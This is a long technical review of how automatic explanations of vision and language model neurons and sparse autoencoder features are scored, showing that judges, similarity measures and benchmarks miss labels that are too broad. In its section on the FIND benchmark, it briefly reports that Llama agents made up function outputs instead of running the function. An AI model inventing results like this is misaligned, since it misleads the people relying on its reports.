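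Poor perception therefore limits any current method that relies on these models for fine distinctions. Better perception may not be enough, though, because a model that recognises a minivan when "minivan" is among the options won't necessarily produce the word without them. GPT-4 Turbo picked the right car model from a list more than half the time but almost never named it in full without one. An explainer gets no list, but it usually gets several pictures of the same thing, which may help. These tests used one picture at a time.

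### CLIP and SigLIP

CLIP and SigLIP only measure how well an image fits a given text, so they can't name anything without being given candidate labels. They take little compute to use as judges, and they are often better at fine distinctions than the larger models built on top of them. Ghosh and colleagues report that Molmo, a vision-language model with a CLIP encoder, averaged 68 per cent on their five-option questions, while the encoder alone got 87 per cent. Even the best vision-language model they tested scored 4.6 points below its own encoder.

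These encoders also fail on harder distinctions. When Lawrence and colleagues had them choose from a full list of bird species, CLIP-L got 7.7 per cent right and SigLIP 3.7 per cent. BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on pictures of living things, got 17 per cent. The SigLIP model was the same size as the one Oikarinen and colleagues use for their automatic scoring. None of these tests includes a SigLIP result for cars, and the model's low score on obscure birds doesn't mean that it confuses minivans with station wagons.

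Even CLIP-L's 77.5 per cent on car models overstates how well it would do as a judge. In that test, it chose from a list that always included the right name, so it only had to score that name above the others for the same picture. A judge has to compare different pictures against one label. If CLIP scores a clear photograph of a station wagon higher for "minivan" than a dark photograph of a real minivan, no cutoff will sort both correctly, although CLIP might pick the right name for each from a list.

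### Image generators

Methods such as LINE and CoSy don't need a judge because they generate pictures from the label, but the generator then has to be able to draw a minivan accurately.

Yu and colleagues tested three models that can both recognise and generate images. Each model generated pictures from the names of fine-grained classes, and a simple classifier used the model's own image features to predict the class. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on real photographs and on the generated pictures.

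| Model | Aircraft, photographs | Aircraft, generated | Birds, photographs | Birds, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld-V1 | 62.8% | 27.0% | 86.0% | 64.9% |
| BAGEL | 53.7% | 13.3% | 82.4% | 36.6% |
| BLIP3-o | 79.5% | 36.4% | 85.8% | 65.3% |

The pictures often lacked the features that define the class, and some were plainly wrong. The size of the drop is less certain. For BLIP3-o, the paper's text reports a fall on aircraft from 79 to 56 per cent, while its table shows a larger one. Part of the drop may also come from generated pictures looking unlike photographs, which could cause the classifier to mislabel them even when they show the right aircraft.

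The test included no cars, and I found no test of whether generators can draw a specific type of vehicle. Minivans are common enough that a good generator can probably draw them. If it drew station wagons instead, and the minivan neuron responded to them a little, CoSy's reliability check wouldn't reveal the problem, because "minivans" would still score well above a random class.

Inaccurate pictures can remove the right label's advantage. Suppose that LINE generates five pictures for "minivans" and only two show a minivan. If the unit does not respond to the other three, the label gets 40 per cent of the score it would get if all five did. "Vans" gets the same score if two of its five pictures show minivans and the unit does not respond to the rest, so LINE's scores would not distinguish the right label from the wrong one.

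### People

People are the usual standard for checking models, but they make mistakes too. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the error rate of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose five units with clear concepts, such as lizards, from the classifier ResNet-50 and had nine workers label each of 300 images. The workers' answers were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, judged against ImageNet's labels.

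Some of these errors may be due to haste or to mistakes in ImageNet's own labels. They also don't show how well people make fine distinctions, because telling a lizard from other things is easy. The error rate for minivans and station wagons could well be higher, especially among people who don't know how the two classes differ.

The same people would have little trouble applying the label "vehicles", so their errors would count mostly against the more precise label. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd-sourced evaluation might favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge, and suggest recruiting experts for the latter.

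### What a judge's mistakes cost

In the imagined set of 50,000 images, including 50 minivans and 950 other vehicles, a judge's errors can greatly distort the scores. With a perfect judge, the correct label "minivans" scores 1 on both precision and correlation.

Suppose first that the judge accepts every minivan but also 10 per cent of the other vehicles. That adds 95 false positives to the 50 minivans, so precision falls to 50 / 145, or 0.34, and correlation to 0.59. The judge is still right on 99.8 per cent of all images. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that a correct label was mediocre.

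A less accurate judge can make the right label score no better than one that is too broad. Suppose the judge is right about 62 per cent of the minivans and 62 per cent of the other vehicles, which was InternVL3's accuracy on yes/no questions about similar birds. It then accepts 31 minivans and 361 other vehicles as minivans. The correlation for "minivans" falls to 0.22, the same as for "vehicles" with a judge that recognises vehicles perfectly. This example is pessimistic, because few judges would mistake a fire engine for a minivan.

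Random errors across the whole set are even more harmful. A judge that is wrong on 13 per cent of all images would mark about 6,500 other images as minivans and accept only 43 or 44 of the real minivans.

| Judge | Precision of "minivans" | Correlation of "minivans" | Correlation of "vehicles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Accepts 10% of other vehicles as minivans | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
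| Right on 62% of minivans and of other vehicles | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Wrong on 13% of all images, at random | 0.007 | 0.069 | 0.065 |

In the second and third rows, the judge makes no mistakes about which images show vehicles. In the last row, it makes random errors with both labels, and the two scores are almost the same. A study would need very many images to tell these scores apart reliably, so raw labels from crowd workers need some correction.

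Having more workers label each image reduces errors only partly. If nine people labelled every image and the majority decided, random errors at the same rate would still leave about 150 images wrongly labelled as minivans, three for every real one. At the study's prices, this labelling would cost about $1,800 for a single label.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, which takes into account how rare the concept is. With an error rate of 13 per cent, each "yes" multiplies the odds that an image shows a minivan by 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7. Only one image in 1,000 shows a minivan, so the probability is about 4 per cent after two people say yes and 67 per cent after four.

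They got the best results by replacing this general starting probability with SigLIP's estimate for each image. If SigLIP gives an image a 50 per cent chance of showing a minivan, two yes answers raise it to 98 per cent. In their tests, this method needed about a fifth as many ratings as the others to reach the same accuracy.

The correction assumes that people make errors independently and at the same rate on every image. That is reasonable for careless clicks, but not for images where most people mistake a station wagon for a minivan. If nine out of ten workers make that mistake, asking more workers only makes the wrong answer look more certain. If SigLIP makes the same mistake, its estimate also pushes the result toward the wrong answer. For fine distinctions, a few people who know the difference would probably be more useful than many who don't.

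## What happens when the right answer is known?

A judge's mistakes matter less if researchers know in advance what a unit responds to, because they can compare the label with the known answer instead of having someone sort thousands of images. The answer is known for neurons in a classifier's final layer, which each correspond to a category, and for artificial units that researchers have built around rules they chose. But these tests still need a way to score wrong labels. For a minivan neuron, "vans" is a much smaller mistake than "bananas", and some scoring methods barely count "vans" as a mistake.

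### Final-layer neurons

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the 1,000 final-layer neurons of ResNet-50, where the right answer for each neuron is the name of its class. They gave the method the 1,000 class names as its vocabulary and ImageNet's validation images as its probing set. It picked the right name for 95 per cent of the neurons.

Many of those classes are similar to each other. ResNet-50 has 118 neurons for dog breeds and 59 for birds. Even if all 50 mistakes were among these 177 neurons, CLIP-Dissect would still have named 72 per cent of them correctly. The average doesn't show whether it named any of the ten car classes correctly, since all ten could be among the 50 mistakes.

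CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary contained only class names, so it could mislabel a minivan neuron as "station wagon" but not as "cars" or "vehicles". The 95 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often the method would choose a label that is too broad.

Oikarinen and Weng also ran the test with a much less suitable probing set, CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs or birds. Accuracy over all 1,000 neurons fell to 46 per cent. CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog neurons (39 per cent) and the right species for 22 of the 59 bird neurons (37 per cent), which implies that it got about 48 per cent of the other neurons right. It correctly labelled the neurons for two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because both the classifier and CLIP scored these pictures as slightly heron-like.

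Random guessing among the 118 breeds would get about one right, so 46 is well above chance. Weak activations on unrelated pictures evidently carry some information about fine distinctions, which a method that uses only the captions of the top images would miss.

### Partial credit for a near miss

Exact matching doesn't work for methods that write free text. A correct label such as "people carriers" would count as wrong because the official class name is "minivan". Oikarinen and Weng therefore also measured how similar each label was to the class name. A text encoder turns the label into a list of numbers **u** and the class name into a list **v**, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

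similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

Identical texts score 1. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists of numbers, so they score higher than unrelated ones. Oikarinen and Weng used two encoders, the text half of CLIP and mpnet, which is a model for comparing sentences.

Bai and colleagues evaluated Describe-and-Dissect with the same scores and compared it only with MILAN. They left out methods with fixed vocabularies, arguing that a vocabulary can include the class name or something close to it, which would be an unfair advantage. MILAN's scores are identical in the two papers, so it seems reasonable to put the results together. All the scores are averages over the final-layer neurons of ResNet-50.

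| Method | Vocabulary | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Its own list of concepts | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| MILAN | Free | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Free | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | The 1,000 class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Describe-and-Dissect clearly did better than MILAN. Its captioning model contributed little to this advantage. When Bai and colleagues replaced the captions with the best match from a list of 20,000 words, the scores hardly changed (0.76 and 0.45).

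The last row of the table shows how generous the scores are. CLIP-Dissect gave 950 neurons exactly the right name, and each of these scored 1. For the average to reach 0.9902, the 50 wrong names must have had an average CLIP similarity of

(0.9902 − 0.95) / 0.05 ≈ 0.80

A wrong class name therefore scored 0.80 on average, on a scale where MILAN's labels averaged 0.71. The wrong names were probably often those of similar classes, so "station wagon" for the minivan neuron might well score about 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.49 for mpnet, which penalises such errors more but still gives them about half the maximum score.

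On both measures, Describe-and-Dissect's labels scored lower on average than CLIP-Dissect's wrong labels. This doesn't show that Describe-and-Dissect's labels are worse than wrong class names, because the measures reflect only how similar two texts are. A correct description in unusual words can score low, and a wrong class name can score high if it is similar to the right one, as "minivan" is to "station wagon."

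A second test by Oikarinen and Weng allows exact matching to be compared with similarity. They labelled the final-layer neurons of a scene classifier, and for 267 of them the right name was in the vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect found 155 of these names (58 per cent) and Network Dissection found 117 (44 per cent). The average CLIP similarities were much closer, at 0.91 and 0.89, so anyone who saw only those might conclude that the two methods were about equally good.

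Similarity scores can even favor an uninformative label. Bai and colleagues compared several methods' labels for hidden units with the descriptions people had written for MILAN's training data. Labelling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than any of the methods. They attributed this result to noise and disagreement among the people who wrote the descriptions, and concluded that the data could not serve as a standard for comparing methods. If people describe the same neuron in different ways, a vague word moderately close to all their descriptions can score higher than a precise one close to only a few.

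### Neuron puzzles

OpenAI's team made 19 artificial test cases, called neuron puzzles, for text explainers. Each consists of texts with invented activations that follow a rule the team chose. A broad label would miss some of these rules.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, used the puzzles to compare ways of presenting the same texts to an explainer. Lee and colleagues found OpenAI's original format, a list of tokens with their activations, hard to read and tried four others:

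- "Summary" gives the plain text, followed by a list of the tokens with high activations.
- "Highlight" puts square brackets around those tokens in the text.
- "Highlight and summary" does both.
- The last format does both and adds the activation values of those tokens.

GPT-4 wrote three explanations per puzzle with each format. The project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows the results for three of the puzzles. In one, the neuron fires on historically wrong years. In another, it fires on words for stopping, but only when negated, much like EleutherAI's "stop" feature. In the third, it fires on a word that replaces the usual one in an idiom. The table gives the number of correct explanations out of three, and the average text similarity to the right answer over all 19 puzzles.

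| Prompt format | Wrong years | Negated stopping | Changed idioms | Similarity, all 19 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.856 |
| Summary | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.866 |
| Highlight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.860 |
| Highlight and summary | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.864 |
| The same with activation values | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.864 |

The wrong answers were too broad. With the original prompt, GPT-4 described the first neuron as firing on years in historical events and the second as firing on "verbs related to cessation or stopping". Each label covers everything that activates its neuron but leaves out a further condition for it to fire.

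GPT-4 solved these two puzzles with the summary prompt, which left out the activation numbers, but not with the original prompt, which listed every activation, including the zeros. The texts must therefore have contained enough evidence for the right answer. So an explainer can overlook a distinction that its examples support, which means missing counterexamples may not be the only reason for labels that are too broad.

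The similarity scores barely reflect any of this. The highlight prompt failed all nine attempts on these three puzzles and the summary prompt got all nine right, yet their average scores over the full set differ by less than 0.006, about the size of the standard error. The other 16 puzzles may have offset the gap, and the three on the project page were probably chosen as good illustrations. Still, "words for stopping" and "words for stopping, when negated" are very similar texts, so one would expect a small difference in scores.

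The marking on the project page was also fairly lenient. One explanation marked correct for the second puzzle described phrases about an action continuing, "often" with "stop" in a negative sentence. Read strictly, that description also covers phrases without "stop", such as "she kept walking", on which the neuron presumably does not fire.

Nineteen puzzles are too few to measure much, and the results come from the 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models would probably do better, but a high score would be hard to interpret because the puzzles and answers have been public for years and may be in the models' training data.

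### Functions with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger test, with more than 2,000 small functions that an explainer can run on inputs but can't look inside. About 1,000 work on numbers and 1,000 on strings of letters. The functions most like neurons take a word and return a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport or Greek mythology. There are 140 of these, plus 60 that respond to either of two concepts.

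A language model, Vicuna-13B, plays the part of the neuron. Its instructions tell it to answer 1 if a word is associated with the concept and 0 if it is not. The function returns

*s* = *p*₁ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁)

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Schwettmann and colleagues checked this with words that people had matched to each concept. The average output was 0.85 for matching words and 0.08 for words that belonged to other concepts.

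Explainers were tested in three set-ups. In the first, an agent chose its own words to test. In the second, the explainer got the outputs for ten fixed words, two related to the concept and eight unrelated. In the third, an agent started with the ten words and could then test more.

To score an explanation, a judge reads it and picks which of three words fits it. One word belongs to the hidden concept, and the other two come from other functions chosen at random. The judge makes ten picks per function, and guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table shows the success rates on the functions with hidden concepts.

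| Explainer | Chooses its own words | Gets ten fixed words | Gets ten words, then tests more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The agents without starting words often failed to find the concept. They tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to *The New York Times* or to spiders. They also stopped testing early, with GPT-4 averaging only 4.1 rounds of tests per function. The Llama models often made up the outputs instead of running the function.

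Giving GPT-4 ten fixed words solved most of that problem, and further experiments did not improve its results on these functions. Experiments did help on functions that map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, where GPT-4 scored 0.74 with fixed examples alone and 0.92 when it could also run experiments.

An explainer that has seen only two related words can still score 0.89 because the test rarely requires a precise explanation. If the two words are "car" and "bus", the other eight, which might include "skiing" and "Athens", do not show whether the concept is road transport, public transport or vehicles in general. But suppose that five of the other 139 single concepts have to do with transport. Only about 7 per cent of the judge's choices would then include a second word about transport. The explanation "transport" would lead to the right choice in half of those cases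 by chance and in all the rest, for an expected score of about 0.96.

Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the test is forgiving of less specific descriptions, but they prefer it to having a language model compare two descriptions, which they found even less sensitive to differences such as "transportation" against "road transportation". The results for functions on strings show how forgiving the test is. GPT-4's descriptions of these functions scored 0.82, while the code it wrote to reproduce them was fully correct 23 per cent of the time. Some of that gap must come from the difficulty of writing correct code, but code also can't be vague in the way a description can.

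One of the published examples is very close to the minivan problem. The hidden concept was road transport, and GPT-4 chose which words to test. "Car" gave 0.98, "bus" 0.98 and "motorcycle" 0.95, while "airplane", "boat" and "helicopter" gave almost nothing. "Train" gave only 0.13, yet GPT-4 concluded that the function was selective for "ground transportation vehicles", which is too broad because it includes trains. GPT-4 had tested a good hard negative, but its final description didn't reflect the result. With random words as the alternatives, the judge would hardly ever detect this error.

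Some functions have a deliberate exception. One returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined". Two of the ten test cases for such a function come from the exception, so an explanation that omits it is too broad but could still score 0.8. Schwettmann and colleagues report that language models captured the general behaviour of functions but missed local details like these exceptions. By their count, the best agent given no starting examples failed to describe 48 per cent of all the functions adequately.

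The models in this test are several generations old, and current ones would probably run more experiments and invent fewer results. But their scores would still be weak evidence about fine distinctions unless someone changed the alternatives offered to the judge.

### Artificial vision neurons

For images, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on artificial neurons they had built from object detectors. Each neuron followed a known rule, such as firing on either of two objects, or on one object only when another is also in the picture. The researchers report that MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts who ran their own experiments.

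The conditional rule is the most relevant here. If a unit fires on minivans only when there is a dog in the picture, the description "minivans" is too broad, and testing a picture of a minivan without a dog would reveal this. An agent that gets such units right has shown that it can look for a hard negative. But a missing dog is much easier to see than the difference between a minivan and a station wagon.

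"Comparable to experts" is also a relative standard. MAIA's descriptions can be as good as the experts' and still be wrong if they all overlook the same condition. The result is also specific to GPT-4V, the model that MAIA used in 2024.

This test would be difficult to extend to similar classes because the official description of a unit is only as accurate as the object detector inside it. If the detector sometimes mistakes a station wagon for a minivan, the unit fires on stationwagons too, and the official answer "minivans" is slightly too narrow. An explainer that correctly included station wagons would be marked down. The functions in *FIND* have the same weakness. For example, the function for road transport returned only 0.41 for "bicycle", although bicycles belong on the road.

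### The test that is missing

None of these tests was designed to test whether explainers can tell similar classes apart, and a search for tests from 2025 and 2026 found none in which the known answer is one of several similar classes. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) simulates a neuron whose concept is known. The concept is present in 0.2 per cent of inputs, and the activation averages 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The simulation helps to show how many inputs a reliable score needs, but it treats all inputs without the concept alike, whether they contain something similar to it or something unrelated.

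*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tests explanations of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on pictures of 200 bird species, a fine-grained set of categories. It scores the explanations by how well they predict the features' activations. With one type of autoencoder, the average score on the birds was about 0.35 for two image encoders and 0.16 for a third. Nobody knows the right label for these features, so a low score could mean that the explanation was bad or that the feature had no simple explanation.

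A suitable test wouldn't be hard to build. The final-layer neurons of an ordinary ImageNet classifier already include ten kinds of car and 118 breeds of dog. The main changes would be in the scoring:

- A label should count as correct only if it picks out the neuron's class and none of the similar ones. For free-text labels, a judge could get the ten names of car classes, together with "cars", "vehicles" and "none of these", and choose the one that the label means. This would separate labels that are too broad from labels that name the wrong kind of car.
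- The images used to check a label should include hard negatives, such as station wagons and moving vans for the minivan neuron.
- Methods with a fixed vocabulary should have the broader words available too, so that they can make the mistake.

Existing tests could change in the same way. The judge in *FIND* could choose among "bus", "train" and "boat" instead of "bus", "skiing" and "Athens". The reliability check by Kopf and colleagues could compare the true class with the most similar class instead of a random one.

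The number of neurons also affects the margin of error. If an explainer got half of the ten car neurons right, the margin would be about 31 percentage points. With 118 dog breeds it would be about 9 points, but the task would require detailed knowledge of breeds, and failures could come from lacking that knowledge rather than from using the evidence poorly.

Even a good test of this kind would be easier than explaining hidden units, which have no assigned class. Some methods would also have the correct answer among their candidates from the start. Zaigrajew and colleagues start LINE's scoreboard with ImageNet class names, so it would almost certainly include "minivan" before the language model proposed anything. A high score on final-layer neurons would therefore be weak evidence that a method can explain hidden units, but a low score would be more informative. A method that can't find the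 word "minivan" for a neuron trained to recognize minivans is unlikely to find the right words for a unit that responds to long, high rooflines.

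## How well are ordinary hidden units explained?

When a hidden unit has no known correct label, researchers measure how well a proposed label predicts when the unit fires. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, warn that such scores depend on both the quality of the label and how easy the unit is to explain. They discuss SAE features, but the same applies to any hidden unit. Comparing several labels on the same unit helps, because the difficulty of explaining that unit then affects all their scores.

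### A crowd-sourced test of 200 neurons

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The methods were Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA and INVERT, a 2023 method that picks the class or broader category whose images the unit's activations best separate from other images. Each method had to give a single concept per neuron, so Linear Explanations could not use its weighted sums of concepts.

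Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label with 15 images at a time and selected the ones that fit. For each label, three people judged each of 180 images, and the whole study cost $2,160. A 2025 version had two people judge each of 90 images.

The score is the correlation between activations and verdicts over all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. To estimate it from 180 images, the team used *importance sampling*, which draws some images more often than others and then weights each one to correct for this. The best probability for drawing an image *x* is proportional to its contribution to the correlation:

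*q*(*x*) ∝ |*ā*(*x*) · *c̄*(*x*)|

Here *ā*(*x*) is the activation and *c̄*(*x*) is the verdict on whether the image fits, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Since the verdicts don't exist yet, the formula uses SigLIP's predictions instead. The team gave this formula a weight of 80 per cent and random sampling 20 per cent. They estimated that this cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

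The saving comes mostly from finding images that activate the unit. For the minivan unit with the label "vehicles", if SigLIP made no mistakes, about 139 of the 180 draws would be minivans, 38 would show no vehicle and only 3 would show some other vehicle, about as many as random sampling would find. Nearly all the evidence that the label is too broad comes from those three images. About one in 28 such samples would contain no other vehicles, and "vehicles" would then score about 1 instead of 0.22. Such errors partly cancel in an average over 100 neurons, but the score for any single label is rough, and the team expected it to be off by 20 to 25 per cent on average.

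Workers in the final version's trial run were wrong about 23 per cent of the time, more often than in the earlier version's trial, so the team again combined their answers using Bayes' rule. One analysis used SigLIP to set the starting probability for each image. The other started every image at 5 per cent, so the verdicts came from the workers alone. The table gives the average correlations.

| Method | ResNet-50, people and SigLIP | ResNet-50, people alone | ViT-B/16, people and SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people alone |
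|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is uncertain. It uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so scoring that also relies on SigLIP may favour it. If SigLIP misapplies a word in the same way when choosing and scoring a label, the label's score will be too high. When scoring relies on people alone, the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks to 0.024 on ResNet-50 and 0.009 on ViT-B/16, neither statistically significant. The lead over the other three methods is significant in both analyses.

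Even the best average, 0.245, is only slightly above what "vehicles" would score for the minivan unit, partly because many neurons don't correspond to a single concept. One ResNet-50 neuron in the study fires on both trains and invertebrates, so any single phrase leaves something out. When the team let Linear Explanations combine concepts and used SigLIP alone as the judge, the method's average rose from 0.24 to 0.38 on ResNet-50, with 4.7 concepts per neuron. On ViT-B/16 it rose from 0.30 to 0.35, with only 1.8 concepts per neuron. The limit of one concept therefore seems to matter more for ResNet-50.

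Poor labels are also part of the problem. On ViT-B/16, using only human ratings, Linear Explanations scored about 50% higher than Describe-and-Dissect on the same neurons. So for many of these neurons, Describe-and-Dissect missed a better single concept.

A few neurons had labels that scored much higher than average. One neuron in ViT-B/16 seems to fire only on ibexes and mountain goats, and several neurons in that layer had a label that scored above 0.5. ImageNet has separate classes for ibexes and bighorn sheep, so the ibex neuron may be a fine-grained unit. To confirm this, someone would have to check its activations on bighorn sheep and other horned animals.

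The workers often disagreed about whether an image fit a label. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the ViT-B/16 labels. Kappa was 0.40 in the trial run, where the labels were ImageNet classes and categories, and 0.77 when three of the researchers rated images from that run. Careless answers can't explain all of the disagreement, because the same kind of worker agreed more in the trial, so some of the automatic labels must have been hard to apply. For example, MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which can't be matched to an image.

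The results for the two methods based on language models are also somewhat dated. MAIA ran on GPT-4o from August 2024, and Describe-and-Dissect used Llama 3.1 8B in place of GPT-3.5. In the first run, MAIA produced no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the ViT-B/16 neurons, and the team had to repeat those experiments. A newer model would probably fail less often.

The same team also tested whether people could find relevant neurons by searching the labels. For each of the 100 classes in another image collection, CIFAR-100, they took the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name. They used AUC to measure how well that neuron separated the class from the rest. The average AUC was 0.75 for Linear Explanations and between 0.72 and 0.73 for the other three methods tested. Guessing would give 0.5, so the labels do help. But 0.75 is a modest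 score, because most pictures outside a class look nothing like it and should be easy to separate.

### LINE's labels

Newer methods might do better, and Zaigrajew and colleagues report high scores for LINE. They labelled 100 units in each of six networks and scored the labels in two ways. The first was CoSy, which uses generated pictures and so can't detect labels that are too narrow. The second was the correlation between a unit's activations and SigLIP's ratings of real photographs. The table shows the averages over the six networks.

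| Method | CoSy AUC | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

With real photographs, Describe-and-Dissect moves from last place to second. It beats LINE on the two networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. LINE therefore clearly leads only on the measure that its search increases.

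LINE and CoSy also use the same image generator, SDXL, which evidently inflated LINE's CoSy scores somewhat. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods, and its correlation on photographs hardly changed.

All the correlations are far lower than in the crowd study, even where the two teams tested the same layer. Both scored labels for ResNet-50's last hidden layer with SigLIP and photographs from ImageNet's validation set:

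| Method | Score in *Beyond Top Activations* | Score in the LINE paper |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.048 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.066 |

The two papers also rank the three methods in opposite orders. One likely cause is the way each team used SigLIP. A raw similarity score varies a lot among pictures that don't contain the concept, and this variation lowers the correlation with a unit that is inactive on all of them. Probabilities avoid this problem because they stay close to zero for these pictures. The teams also used different language models for Describe-and-Dissect, and may have given the other methods different vocabularies. Whatever the cause, the set-up matters more here than the choice of method, and neither paper's ranking of the three methods is reliable.

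For about 75 per cent of the units, LINE returned one of the ImageNet class names it started with. It's doubtful that so many hidden units respond to just one class, since the AlexNet study found that even very selective hidden units respond to many images of other classes. The class that activates a unit most will often get the highest score in LINE's search, even if the unit responds to several. Zaigrajew and colleagues concede that CoSy may favour specific labels.

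One unit in DINOv3, an image encoder, shows how hard it is to judge such a label. LINE called the unit "hen", while CLIP-Dissect and INVERT gave labels like "chicken". Zaigrajew and colleagues consider "hen" more precise. It is narrower, but whether it is more accurate depends on whether the unit also fires on cocks. ImageNet has a separate class for cocks, and testing the unit on that class's fifty validation photographs would largely answer the question. Generated pictures of hens can't answer it, because they don't show how the unit responds to cocks.

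They also checked some labels by using an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a photograph. When a volcano or a steam train was removed, the activation of the corresponding unit dropped to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the unit responds to something about the object and not to the background, but it doesn't show whether the label is too broad or too narrow. If a red minivan were removed from a photograph, the minivan unit's activation would drop, and the labels "vehicles" and "red minivans" would both pass. A more useful edit would replace the steam train with a diesel one, to test whether the unit responds specifically to steam trains.

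### SAE features in image models

Neurons that fire on several kinds of input may simply be hard to label, and SAE features are supposed to be easier. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* tests this for image models by adapting OpenAI's simulation method:

1. A vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, describes each square of a four-by-four grid laid over the picture.
2. A language model from Google's Gemma family reads the descriptions for five pictures that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation in each square, and writes an explanation.
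3. The same model then acts as the simulator and predicts the activation in each square of ten other pictures, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones.

The study covers three types of sparse autoencoder, three image encoders and three image collections. Average scores across the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions, the score fell to about zero, so the explanations carry some information. But these scores come from a mix of top and random pictures, which favours broad labels, so they would probably be lower over a whole collection.

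Scores depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders scored at most 0.17, while those trained by matching pursuit scored at least 0.27. The explainer was the same throughout, so some of the low scores must reflect features that are harder to describe.

The explainer was given poor captions, though. The researchers asked LLaVA to describe texture, shapes and colours, but did not ask it to identify the object. A square from a photograph of a minivan might be described as "a smooth silver surface with a dark rectangle", which fits any silver car. Most of the common words in the resulting explanations were generic. The researchers acknowledge that the captions lose information, and suggest that newer models could process the pictures directly.

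One of the three collections consists entirely of birds, so even its random pictures show similar classes. If the explanations missed fine distinctions, they might score lower on this collection. Scores were lower than on the ImageNet pictures in six of the nine comparisons, but the averages were close, at 0.23 and 0.25. The scoring could hide missed distinctions because it compares squares. The explanation "bird" gets credit for predicting that a feature fires on the bird and not on the sky, even if the feature fires on only one species.

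A small survey supports the scoring method. Sixteen people did the same task as Gemma for two features, and their scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62 across 14 pictures. With so few pictures, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma did better than the average person on both features. But the features responded to branches and water, which are easy to name and not closely similar to anything else in the pictures.

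### Neurons and features in language models

In what is still the best-known test on language models, Huang and colleagues (2023) found high error rates even among OpenAI's top-rated explanations of GPT-2 neurons. Recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50 (the paper uses the two terms the other way round), so the average explanation was both too broad and too narrow.

They also tested whether the neurons play the role that their explanations suggest. If a neuron represents a concept, changing its activation should change how the model handles that concept, but they found little or no evidence that it does. This matters to anyone who wants to control a model by editing neurons, though the explanations may still correctly describe which texts activate the neurons.

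That study is now mainly of historical interest, because both the explainer and the neurons are old, and researchers have largely moved on to SAE features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested these features without needing a written explanation of each one. A language model read texts that activate a feature and wrote similar ones, and the researchers checked whether the feature fired on the new texts. Many features that had scored well on interpretability often failed to fire. People who compared the texts confirmed that the new ones resembled the originals.

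Such a failure may mean that the feature has arbitrary gaps, like the "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short", or that it draws a fine distinction the language model missed. For example, if a feature fires only on texts about minivans, and the model writes new texts about family cars in general, the feature won't fire on most of them. In either case, a description of what the original texts have in common would be too broad. The researchers also found that features in larger autoencoders fired less reliably on the new texts. This fits both explanations, since larger autoencoders have finer features and more absorption.

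### Are the labels usually too broad or too narrow?

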